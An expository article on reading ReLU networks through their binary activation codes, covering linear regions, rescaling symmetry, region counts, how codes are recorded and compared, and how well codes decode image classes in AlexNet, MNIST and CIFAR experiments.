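# Reading neural networks through which ReLU units are active

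## ReLU units, on/off codes and the regions they mark out

A neural network turns an input, a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of units. A unit in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the number the unit sends to the next layer. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, has been among the most common choices since about 2010. It leaves a positive pre-activation as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

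For any one input, a ReLU unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. The activation code of that input is a string with one bit for each hidden unit, 1 for on and 0 for off. Papers also call it an activation pattern, submask, neural code, bit vector or sign code. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) write the output of a unit as its bit times its pre-activation, so the bit acts as a gate that lets the value through when it is 1 and blocks it when it is 0. The code does not record how strongly a unit fires when it is on.

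Researchers more often study a network using the magnitudes of its activations. A layer's outputs for one input form an activation vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit. Researchers may look for a direction in this space along which some property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph, becomes more pronounced. Or they may train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations. Both methods treat properties as matters of degree, whereas the on/off codes of two inputs either match at a given unit or differ.

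Every input has both a region and a position within that region. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each unit's output into a sign and a magnitude, where the signs identify the region and the magnitudes give the position. It applies the same split to smooth activation functions, which have no exact off state. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) similarly gives each input a discrete region label alongside its continuous representation. It is easiest to see what a region is, and why codes mark regions out, in a network small enough to draw.

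### A network with three hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer and a single output f:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- f = h1 + h2 − 2·h3

For the input (0.8, 0.6), the pre-activations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. All are positive, so the code is 111 and f = 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.6. For (0.3, 0.4), the third pre-activation is −0.3, so unit h3 is off, the code is 110, and f = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

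Each unit switches along a straight line in the input plane: h1 where x1 = 0, h2 where x2 = 0, and h3 where x1 + x2 = 1. Three bits allow eight codes, but these lines divide the plane into only seven regions. The code 001 never occurs because x1 and x2 would both have to be at or below zero while their sum exceeded 1.

| Code | Where it occurs | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |
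| 100 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x2 |
| 110 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 |
| 101 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − 2·x2 |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − 2·x1 − x2 |
| 111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 |

A region is the set of all inputs that share one code over all the hidden layers. Within each of the seven regions, the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear expression plus a constant. The code determines this function, but inputs with the same code can have different outputs. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, 0.9) both have code 111, yet f is 0.6 for one and −0.1 for the other. If the network classified inputs by the sign of f, this region would contain members of both classes.

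### Why the network is affine on each region

The formulas in the table follow from writing the layer with matrices. Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let b = (0, 0, −1). The pre-activations are Wx + b. Applying the ReLU to them has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D that carries the code on its diagonal, so h = D(Wx + b). With the output weights v = (1, 1, −2),

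f = vD(Wx + b) = (vDW)x + vDb.

Inside a region, D does not change, so vDW and vDb are constants and f is affine. For code 111, D is the identity matrix, vW = (−1, −1) and vb = 2, so f(x) = 2 − x1 − x2. For code 110, D removes the third unit, so f(x) = x1 + x2.

A deeper network repeats the step. With two hidden layers,

f(x) = W3·D2(W2·D1(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3,

and each further layer adds another diagonal matrix and another affine map. Once the code has fixed all the diagonal matrices, what remains is a chain of affine maps, and such a chain is itself affine. Its coefficients show how the output responds to small changes in each input.

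The same reasoning shows that each region is convex. A first-layer bit indicates whether a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant is positive, so fixing that bit restricts the input to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more). With the first-layer bits fixed, the second-layer pre-activations are also affine functions of the input, so fixing each second-layer bit adds another constraint of the same type, and so on up the network. A region is the overlap of all these half-spaces, which makes it convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves this by induction over the layers for every piecewise linear activation function. Convexity is useful in practice because if two inputs share a code, so does every input on the straight segment between them.

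Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through an example with two hidden layers of three units each, no biases and inputs x and y. For code 110110, the first three bits require x > 0 and y > 0, and the first layer outputs (x, y, 0). The second-layer pre-activations are then y − x, y and 0. The remaining bits also require y > x, so the region is the wedge y > x > 0, where the network outputs −x.

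Conventions differ for a unit whose pre-activation is exactly zero, as the last unit's is throughout the wedge in that example. Stargalla and colleagues count zero as off, as do Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser (2024) in *CantorNet*. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues count it as on, which would change the code to 110111. Hanin and Rolnick exclude points with a zero pre-activation from every region. The choice usually affects only the boundaries, which have no volume, but a unit with no bias can have a zero pre-activation over a whole region if all its inputs are zero there.

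Small changes to the weights shift the boundaries but seldom change which codes exist. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) prove in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that, for networks without biases, almost every setting of the weights has a neighbourhood in which the set of codes found on full-dimensional regions stays the same.

### When two codes share one function

Each code determines one affine function, but several codes can determine the same one. The seven codes in the network above give seven different formulas. If the output weight on h3 were 0 instead of −2, codes 110 and 111 would both give x1 + x2. Lewandowski and colleagues state that activation patterns and linear regions correspond one to one, which is true of the network above but not in general.

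Stargalla and colleagues give a sharper example, the function ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Where x1 is negative and x2 positive, all three units are off and the output is 0. Where x1 is positive and x2 negative, all three are on and the output is x1 − x2 − (x1 − x2), which is also 0. The codes 000 and 111 differ in every bit but correspond to the same affine function, so a large difference between codes does not necessarily mean a large difference in what the network computes.

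Part of the confusion comes from the term "linear region", for which Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, no two of them equivalent. Some define a region by its code and others by the function alone. Their two-layer example has seven codes, of which five cover an area and two occur only along a ray, but only three distinct affine functions. Hanin and Rolnick name two ways that different codes can share a function. An entire layer can be off, which merges many regions into one, or the weights can happen to make neighbouring formulas coincide. They show that for generic weights most regions have their own function, so the number of codes is close to the number of functions.

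### Rescaling a unit changes its magnitude and leaves its bit alone

One of the main reasons for reading codes is a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying any hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a number c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), the unit's output is multiplied by c, and the new outgoing weights cancel this exactly. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the short proof for networks of any depth. The unit's bit also stays the same, because multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number cannot change its sign.

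With c = 0.1, this rescaling turns h3 into ReLU(0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.1) and changes its output weight from −2 to −20.

| Input | Activations before | Activations after | Code | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.04) | 111 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 110 | 0.7 |
| (1.2, 0.9) | (1.2, 0.9, 1.1) | (1.2, 0.9, 0.11) | 111 | −0.1 |

The change leaves the codes and outputs the same for every input, but it alters the distances between activation vectors. Before the change, the nearest neighbour of (0.8, 0.6) in activation space is (0.3, 0.4), at a distance of 0.67, while (1.2, 0.9) is 0.86 away. Afterwards, the nearest neighbour is (1.2, 0.9), at 0.50, while (0.3, 0.4) is 0.54 away. A researcher who grouped inputs by these distances would reach opposite conclusions about the two networks.

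Rankings of units by variance are just as fragile. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning networks, points out that rescaling a unit by s multiplies the variance of its activation by s², so separate rescalings can put units with nonzero variance in any order. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights, which cancels the factor s. A retrained linear probe can also compensate by dividing its own weight on the unit by s. On/off codes need no such correction. The symmetry is therefore a reason to distrust raw magnitudes, though they may still carry information.

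The on/off states also help identify a network up to rescaling. *G-SGD* (2018) proves that two networks are rescaled copies of each other exactly when every path from an input, through one unit per layer, to an output has the same product of weights in both networks and is active for the same inputs. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, as Bona-Pellissier and colleagues recall, but it swaps the two units' bits in the code. Comparing codes from two separately trained networks bit by bit therefore requires matching up their units first.

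### How many regions there are

A network with one hidden layer of n units and d inputs has at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) cites this bound, which is a classical result about hyperplanes. For example, three lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

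Depth can greatly increase the number of regions. Suppose the toy network has a second hidden layer with one unit, h4 = ReLU(f − 0.5), which switches where f = 0.5. Among positive inputs, this happens along two parallel segments, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5, because the first layer maps both to the same value. The new boundary is straight inside each old region and bends where it crosses into the next. It cuts six of the seven regions in two (in region 000, f is always 0), making 13 regions. Four units in a single layer could produce at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.

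Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding. The first layer folds the plane along the line x1 + x2 = 1, and any cut that a later layer makes in the folded sheet reappears in each of the copies underneath. By choosing weights that fold repeatedly, they show that a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, n being at least d, can have at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

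regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number grows exponentially with L. The ceiling for any network with N hidden units is 2^N, the number of possible codes. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units the formula gives 16⁴ × 529, about 34.7 million regions.

These are the best weights that a mathematician could find for the purpose. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has with ordinary weights, and the answer is far smaller. They take a network with N hidden units, d inputs, one output and no shared weights, and they draw its weights and biases at random under four conditions:

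1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases has a density too, given the weights and the other biases.
3. The gradient of each unit's pre-activation with respect to the input is bounded on average: for every m ≥ 1 and at every input, the mean of its length to the power m is at most A^m for some constant A.
4. The density of any k biases, given everything else, never exceeds B^k for some constant B.

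Then, for any cube of input space above a certain size, the expected number of regions in the cube divided by its volume is at most (T·N)^d / d! when N ≥ d, and at most 2^N when N ≤ d. The constant T depends only on A and B. Depth enters the formula only through T, which stays bounded for wide networks at initialization.

The intuition is clearest for a single input, where the code changes only when some pre-activation crosses zero. To produce many regions, a unit's pre-activation must cross zero many times, so it must vary over a wide range or the unit's bias must fall within a narrow one. Random weights rarely produce this behavior, and gradient descent seems to have trouble learning it. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) has since proved that in very wide random networks with one input, the expected number of regions is, to leading order, the number of units plus one, or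 about one crossing per unit. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) derives related formulas for networks of finite width.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that A and B stay small during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained the network with three layers of 32 units each to memorise random labels for points in the plane. Their estimate for its number of regions is N²/2, or 4,608, and the network started close to that. The number rose over 2,000 epochs of training, especially when there was more to memorise, but it stayed within a small multiple of its starting value. The folding construction produces 34.7 million regions in a network of the same size. In a network of the same shape trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they counted regions along lines through the input space and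 found roughly as many regions as the network's 96 units.

The regions are few on these lines and planes, but calling them few is misleading for the whole input space of an image classifier. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with 96 hidden units has fewer units than inputs. The theorem's bound is then 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, which is the number of possible on/off codes, so it rules none of them out. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under any of the six definitions, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. For networks of realistic size, the codes we can find in practice are the ones that actual inputs produce.

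## Recording codes and measuring how far apart they are

To read a trained network through its codes, a researcher first has to collect the codes that real inputs produce. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the weights, switch off anything random, such as dropout (which silences random units during training), and run a set of inputs through the network.
2. For each chosen unit, write 1 if the pre-activation is above zero and 0 otherwise.
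3. Store the bits as one string per input, with the units always in the same order.
4. Drop the units that are on for every input or off for every input.
5. Compare the remaining strings.

In pseudocode:

```
for each input x:
    z = pre-activations of the chosen units when the network runs on x
    code[x] = (z > 0)

p    = share of inputs for which each unit is on
keep = units with 0 < p < 1

for each pair of inputs a, b, using only the units in keep:
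    hamming = count(code[a] XOR code[b]) / number of units in keep
    jaccard = count(code[a] AND code[b]) / count(code[a] OR code[b])
```

The pre-activation here is the ReLU's input, so if the network normalises a layer before its ReLU, the recording must come after the normalisation. Thresholding the ReLU's output instead gives the same bits under the "> 0" rule but fails under the "≥ 0" rule, because the output is never negative, so every bit would be 1.

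*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* finds which inputs share a code without measuring distances. It converts each code to a short hash and groups inputs with the same hash, which adds little to the computation needed to run the network.

Units that are constant, meaning always on or always off across a dataset, are common. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) shows the codes of ten ReLU units for 100 inputs, and one of the ten is off for every input. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found a large proportion of units in a trained network to be constant over the training set. Constant units can't be used to distinguish inputs, but they affect the measurements. Both kinds reduce a Hamming distance expressed as a fraction of all units, and always-on units increase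 a Jaccard overlap. A unit that is constant on one dataset may vary on another, so the list of units to drop should be made from one reference set and then kept fixed.

### One layer or all of them

Finding the exact affine function that the network applies to an input requires the bits from every hidden layer, because two inputs can have the same last-layer code but activate different units in earlier layers.

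For questions about what an input contains, a single late layer is often enough. Srivastava and colleagues record only the last layer before the output. They reason that units in deeper layers switch according to information that earlier layers have extracted, so their bits should relate more closely to the task. This also keeps the codes short, at 1,000 bits for one of their MNIST networks.

He and colleagues compared codes from different layers of networks with five hidden layers of 40 units each, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first layer gave almost every image its own code, but those codes were relatively poor at identifying the class. In higher layers, more images shared codes and the classes became easier to identify. The last layer's codes identified the class about as well as codes from the whole network.

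Adding layers to a code can split a group of inputs that share it but can never merge two groups, so longer codes saturate sooner. Wide layers also have more influence on a joint Hamming distance, where a layer of 4,096 units has about 41 times the weight of a layer of 100. Computing one distance per layer and averaging the results avoids this imbalance.

Padding in the stored code can also distort distances. He and colleagues define the code as a matrix with one row per layer and as many columns as the widest layer has units, and fill the unused entries with zeros. For layers of 100 and 10 units, the matrix has 200 entries, 90 of them padding. Two codes that differ in 11 of the 110 real bits are 0.10 apart, but dividing by the size of the matrix gives 0.055.

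### Convolutional layers, pooling and residual addition

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image. Each set of weights is a channel, and each channel has a grid of units, one per position. Keeping one bit per position preserves the exact gates, but the codes are long, and shifting the image slightly can change many bits. Göring and colleagues describe a layer with 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, which produces 16,384 bits per image. They divide each grid into four quarters and keep the majority bit of each quarter, which leaves 1,024 bits.

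A majority vote is a strict rule for a sparse layer. Each quarter of an 8 × 8 grid has 16 positions, so at least nine must be on for the bit to be 1. If each position were on 30% of the time, independently of the others, the bit would be 1 in about 3% of cases. A channel that responds strongly to a wheel in one corner of a quarter would be recorded as off. Taking the maximum instead sets the bit to 1 if any position is on.

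How much the positions matter depends on the task. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) studied AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected hidden layers. They kept only the value of each channel's largest response in the fifth layer and fed these values to simple classifiers. On photographs with 20 object classes, the score for naming the objects fell from 65.6 to 62.5 out of 100, while the score for locating them fell from 47.6 to 25.4. One value per channel therefore seems adequate for identifying objects but not for locating them.

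Max-pooling, which replaces each small window of positions with its largest value, makes codes denser if the recording comes after it. If nine positions are each on 20% of the time, independently, their maximum is on 87% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues record their first, second and fifth layers after pooling and the others directly after the ReLU, so the percentages of non-zero responses they report are not all comparable:

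| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero responses (%) | 87.5 | 44.5 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 16.1 | 21.6 |

Recording before pooling captures the actual ReLU gates, and Göring and colleagues do this at the first layer of their residual networks. In a network with max-pooling, even a full set of these gates does not determine the network's affine function, because it also depends on which position in each pooling window has the largest value.

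A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. In the version that Göring and colleagues use, one ReLU acts inside the block and another acts after the addition. They record bits from both, because the network's path depends on both. If the block's input reaches the addition unchanged, it is never negative, because it came from an earlier ReLU. The second ReLU is then off only when the block subtracts at least as much as the input supplied, so its bit partly reflects earlier blocks.

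Göring and colleagues also record signs after the additions in vision transformers. No activation function follows these additions, so the bits show whether a running total is positive but are not gates.

### Zero as the threshold, or the k largest units

Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU because the unit switches there. It needs no tuning, and rescaling a unit cannot change the bit. Sigmoid units have no natural switching point because their outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Srivastava and colleagues call thresholds for them somewhat arbitrary and say the best one has to be found by trial.

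The alternative is to write 1 for the k most active units and 0 for the rest. Every code then has exactly k ones, which suits algorithms that search for frequent combinations of units, because their search space grows exponentially with the number of active units per input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining*, needed such codes and measured what the conversion loses.

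They cut photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene into overlapping patches of 128 × 128 pixels and ran each patch through a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. From the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, they kept the k largest activations for each patch, either with their original magnitudes or replaced by ones. They then took each unit's maximum over all patches of an image and trained a linear classifier on these maxima.

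| k | Accuracy with k magnitudes (%) | Accuracy with k ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.10 | 54.34 |
| 20 | 56.33 | 59.15 |
| 50 | 60.34 | 61.35 |
| 100 | 61.68 | 61.29 |

Accuracy was 65.15% with all 4,096 magnitudes, and discarding all but the top 100 units lowered it by 3.5 points. Replacing the magnitudes of the top k units with ones improved accuracy for k up to 50 and lowered it by 0.4 points at k = 100. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the discriminative information lies in which units are the largest. However, the experiment used the magnitudes to choose which units to set to one, so it does not show that magnitudes are dispensable.

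For the same reason, rescaling a unit can change a top-k code. In the three-unit network of the previous section, the input (1.2, 0.9) gives activations of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, so its top-2 code is 101. Rescaling the third unit by 0.1 lowers its activation to 0.11 and changes the top-2 code to 110, while the ordinary code stays at 111.

Local winner-take-all and maxout layers can also be recorded as binary codes. Both consist of small blocks of units, and the unit with the largest pre-activation in its block wins. A local winner-take-all layer passes on the winner's value and sets the other units to zero. A maxout layer passes on only the maximum, so the next layer receives one number per block. In both cases, Srivastava and colleagues give the winner a 1 and the other units a 0. For maxout, this means recording the values before the maximum is taken, because the output alone does not identify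 the winner. A block with pre-activations of −0.5 and −0.2 has the code 01, whereas two ReLU units with those values would have the code 00. Each change of winner flips two bits, which affects comparisons with distances from a ReLU layer.

### Hamming distance and Jaccard overlap

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ, often divided by the length of the code. In a network with one hidden layer, the undivided distance is the number of unit boundaries that separate the two inputs. Jaccard overlap is the number of units that are on in both codes divided by the number that are on in at least one. It does not count units that are off in both, and it is undefined when both codes are all zeros.

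The difference between Hamming distance and Jaccard overlap matters most for sparse codes. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each input switches on 50 of them. If two inputs share 25 active units, each also has 25 of its own, so the codes differ in 50 of 1,000 places. The Hamming distance is 0.05 and the Jaccard overlap is 25/75, or 0.33. If the inputs share no active units, the Jaccard overlap is 0 and the Hamming distance is 0.10. That is the largest Hamming distance two such codes can have, even though it looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

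Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated codes would give. If every unit is on independently with probability p, the expected Hamming distance is 2p(1 − p) and the Jaccard overlap is about p/(2 − p). The table applies these formulas to four densities. The 42% comes from *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (Wu, Lin and Tang, 2015), which trained a network to produce binary activations directly.

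| Share of units on | Example | Hamming by chance | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 1,000 units | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 16.1% | AlexNet, layer 6 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 42% | Wu and colleagues' binary code | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 87.5% | AlexNet, layer 1 after pooling | 0.22 | 0.78 |

In the last row, Jaccard overlap is the misleading measure because unrelated dense codes share most of their active units. One remedy is to compare groups of inputs. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) takes the average Jaccard overlap of pairs within a group and subtracts the average for pairs from different groups.

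When all codes have the same number of ones, as top-k codes do, Hamming distance and Jaccard overlap rank neighbours identically, since both depend only on how many active units are shared. When the number varies, the rankings can differ. For example, an input with 50 active units might have two candidates for its nearest neighbour. The first has only 10 active units, all shared, which gives a Hamming distance of 0.04 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.20. The second has 80, of which 40 are shared, which gives 0.05 and 0.44. The first is nearer by Hamming distance, but the second shares more active units and is nearer by Jaccard overlap.

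Both measures can compare units instead of inputs by treating a unit's bits over the whole dataset as its code. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses Jaccard overlap this way, after setting aside units whose bits never change or exactly match another unit's.

### Storage and computing time

A 4,096-bit code takes up 512 bytes, so the codes for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 0.65 GB. Srivastava and colleagues give about 0.5 GB, which would match one million images. The same activations stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers take up 32 times as much space, about 21 GB. The saving depends on packing eight bits into each byte. Many programs use a whole byte for each true-or-false value, which would increase the size of the codes to 5.2 GB.

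Very sparse codes can take even less space when stored as lists of active units. Identifying one of 4,096 units takes 12 bits, so a list is shorter than the full 4,096-bit code when fewer than about 340 units are on. A top-20 code needs 240 bits.

Comparing all pairs is the more demanding step, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Göring and colleagues shorten long codes with a random projection. They write each code as a string of +1s and −1s, multiply it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, and keep only the signs of the results. On average this preserves the order of the distances but not their size. For example, a distance of 0.05 becomes about 0.14, and 0.10 becomes about 0.20. Chance adds an error of roughly 0.015 to the 0.14 with 512 projected bits, and half that with 2,048. Projected distances are therefore comparable only with others from projections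 of the same length.

### What to report

Göring and colleagues document their extraction in unusual detail, yet one appendix gives the projected length as 2,048 bits and another gives 512. One also describes a residual network with max-pooling after the first layer, and the other says that it has none. For another person to reproduce a set of codes, a paper needs to state:

- the trained weights, or the architecture, training recipe and random seed
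- the inputs, their preprocessing, and whether the network was trained on them
- the layers recorded and the order of the units
- the exact point of recording, relative to normalisation, the activation function, pooling and residual addition
- the threshold and the treatment of exact zeros, or the value of k and the rule for ties
- for convolutional layers, whether there is one bit per position or per channel, and how positions were combined
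- which units were dropped as constant, and on which data
- the average share of units that are on, layer by layer
- the distance measure, what it was divided by, and the value given to two all-zero codes
- the length and random seed of any projection, and how pairs were sampled
- the number of distinct codes and the share of them that belong to a single input, which reveal saturation

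## Testing whether codes identify the class of an input

The first thing to check is whether the codes carry information about the inputs, usually their class. In a decoding test, a researcher discards the activation magnitudes, gives the codes to a simple classifier and measures how often it identifies the class correctly. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers studied between 2014 and 2022, which are small by today's standards.

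### How the decoding test works

The test has five steps:

1. Record a layer's codes for a set of training images and a separate set of test images.
2. Fit a simple classifier to the training codes and their labels.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test codes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the continuous activations of the same layer.
5. Compare both results with the accuracy of the network itself.

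The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the class by itself from almost any detailed record of the image. One common choice is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k training codes closest to a test code and takes a majority vote of their labels. Another is a linear classifier, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the code's bits.

Step 4 measures what the magnitudes add to the bits. It does not test the magnitudes alone, because the continuous activations already contain the bits. Step 5 is harder to interpret because the simple classifier differs from the network's output layer in both its decision rule and its input.

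### What magnitudes add at each layer

In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues ran this test on every layer of AlexNet, which they had trained on ImageNet. They used the photographs with 20 object classes described above, about 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They replaced every positive response with 1 and trained a linear classifier on the result. They measured performance by mean average precision, which approaches 100 as the classifier ranks the test images that contain each class above those that don't.

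| Layer | With magnitudes | Bits only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional 3 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| Convolutional 5 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 |
| Fully connected 6 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 0.2 |
| Fully connected 7 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 0.4 |

In the two fully connected layers, the losses are about the size of the margins of error. Among the convolutional layers, the first loses almost a third of its score and the fifth loses 4.8 points, with margins of error below one point. Agrawal and colleagues call the loss negligible for classification in general, but this does not fit the results for the convolutional layers.

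Part of the first layer's loss probably comes from max-pooling, which leaves 87.5% of the layer's responses above zero. A unit that is on 87.5% of the time carries at most 0.54 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a unit that is on half the time. But density can't be the whole explanation, because layer 6 loses almost nothing with 16.1% of its units on, which gives at most 0.64 bits per unit.

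How much the magnitudes matter also depends on the task. In the fifth layer, discarding magnitudes lowers the score for naming objects by 4.8 points, and discarding positions lowers it by 3.1. For locating objects, discarding magnitudes lowers the score only from 47.6 to 45.7, while discarding positions lowers it by 22.2 points.

These scores do not directly measure information. When Agrawal and colleagues kept only the largest response of each channel in the third layer, the score rose from 50.7 to 54.1. Discarding positions cannot add information about the image, but it gave the classifier fewer numbers to fit. A small difference between the scores for bits and magnitudes may also come from how easily the classifier learns from each.

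Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, found a similar change with depth in fully connected ReLU networks. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. For each layer they built three classifiers, which differ in how they estimate the probability of a unit's state given a class:

- The discrete classifier uses only the bit. If a unit is on for 90% of the training images of trousers, the probability of a 1 given trousers is 0.9.
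- The continuous classifier uses the pre-activation, with a smooth curve fitted to the values that each class produces.
- The combined classifier uses the discrete estimate when the unit is off and the continuous one when it is on.

Each classifier converts these estimates into class probabilities and multiplies them across the layer, as though the units were independent. Suppose a unit is on for 90% of trousers and 10% of shirts, and the two classes are equally common. If the unit is on, trousers are nine times as likely as shirts. If three such units are on, the classifier multiplies the odds to get 729 to 1 in favor of trousers.

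In a network with six hidden layers of 100 units, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the combined classifier was the most accurate of the three at the first layer. The differences shrank with depth, and at the later layers all three were nearly equal in accuracy and matched or slightly exceeded the network. Since a pre-activation includes its sign, this means magnitudes in those layers added almost no information about the class beyond the bits, at least for a classifier that treats units as independent.

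The agreement depended on the size of the network. In networks with few layers, the three classifiers did not converge. In narrow networks, the early layers performed worse, and the discrete classifier was affected most. Davel and colleagues also tried sigmoid units, counting outputs above 0.5 as on, and found that the continuous classifier remained slightly better in the deeper layers.

### Simple classifiers compared with the whole network

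Also in 2014, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether nearest neighbours among codes could match a network's own output layer. They took the codes from the last hidden layer and, for MNIST, chose the number of neighbours, k, on a separate validation set. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method got wrong. For ImageNet, an image counts as wrong only if the correct class is not among the top five guesses.

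| Data and network | Network's error (%) | Nearest neighbours on codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| MNIST, local winner-take-all | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| MNIST, maxout | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| MNIST, convolutional maxout | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.94 | 11.36 |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.49 | 43.63 |
| ImageNet, first network | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet, second network | 13.5 | 20.38 |

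The ReLU network made 161 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images and the nearest-neighbour classifier made 158, too small a difference to favour either. The gap is much wider on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it is 9.14 percentage points.

Only part of that gap comes from discarding magnitudes. Nearest neighbours on the continuous activations of the same CIFAR-100 networks had an error of 37.54%, which is 3.05 points above the network's own. Using the values of all units before each maxout block takes its maximum raised the error to 41.37%. Replacing those values with bits added another 2.26 points, which is the loss that Srivastava and colleagues report. The corresponding loss on CIFAR-10 is 1.25 points. Measured against the activations that the network passes on, the losses are 6.09 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.73 points on CIFAR-10. These results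 concern which unit has the largest value in a maxout block, so they are only indirect evidence about ReLU gates.

There is no ImageNet result for nearest neighbours on continuous activations, so we can't tell how much of the 7 to 10 point gap comes from discarding the magnitudes. The better network also had better codes. Srivastava and colleagues predicted that codes would catch up with activations for retrieval as networks improved, but two networks are weak evidence for a trend.

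They used each image's code to search for other ImageNet images of the same class. Over the first five results, the codes had a mean average precision of 58.3, compared with 61.0 for DiffHash, a method that learns binary codes from pairs of images labelled as similar or dissimilar. Over the first 100 results, the scores were 46.7 and 49.5. The network's codes came within three points of DiffHash even though they were not trained for retrieval and DiffHash had the advantage of starting from the network's continuous features.

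In 2021, He and colleagues extended the comparison to deeper convolutional networks, using codes from the whole network. On MNIST, they used nearest neighbours and classified between 98.59% and 99.49% of images correctly across five architectures. On CIFAR-10, they used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities.

| Network | Network's test accuracy (%) | Logistic regression on codes (%) | Difference (points) |
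|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.43 | 92.19 | +0.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.42 | 89.55 | −0.87 |
| ResNet-20 | 90.44 | 88.76 | −1.68 |
| ResNet-32 | 90.45 | 89.05 | −1.40 |

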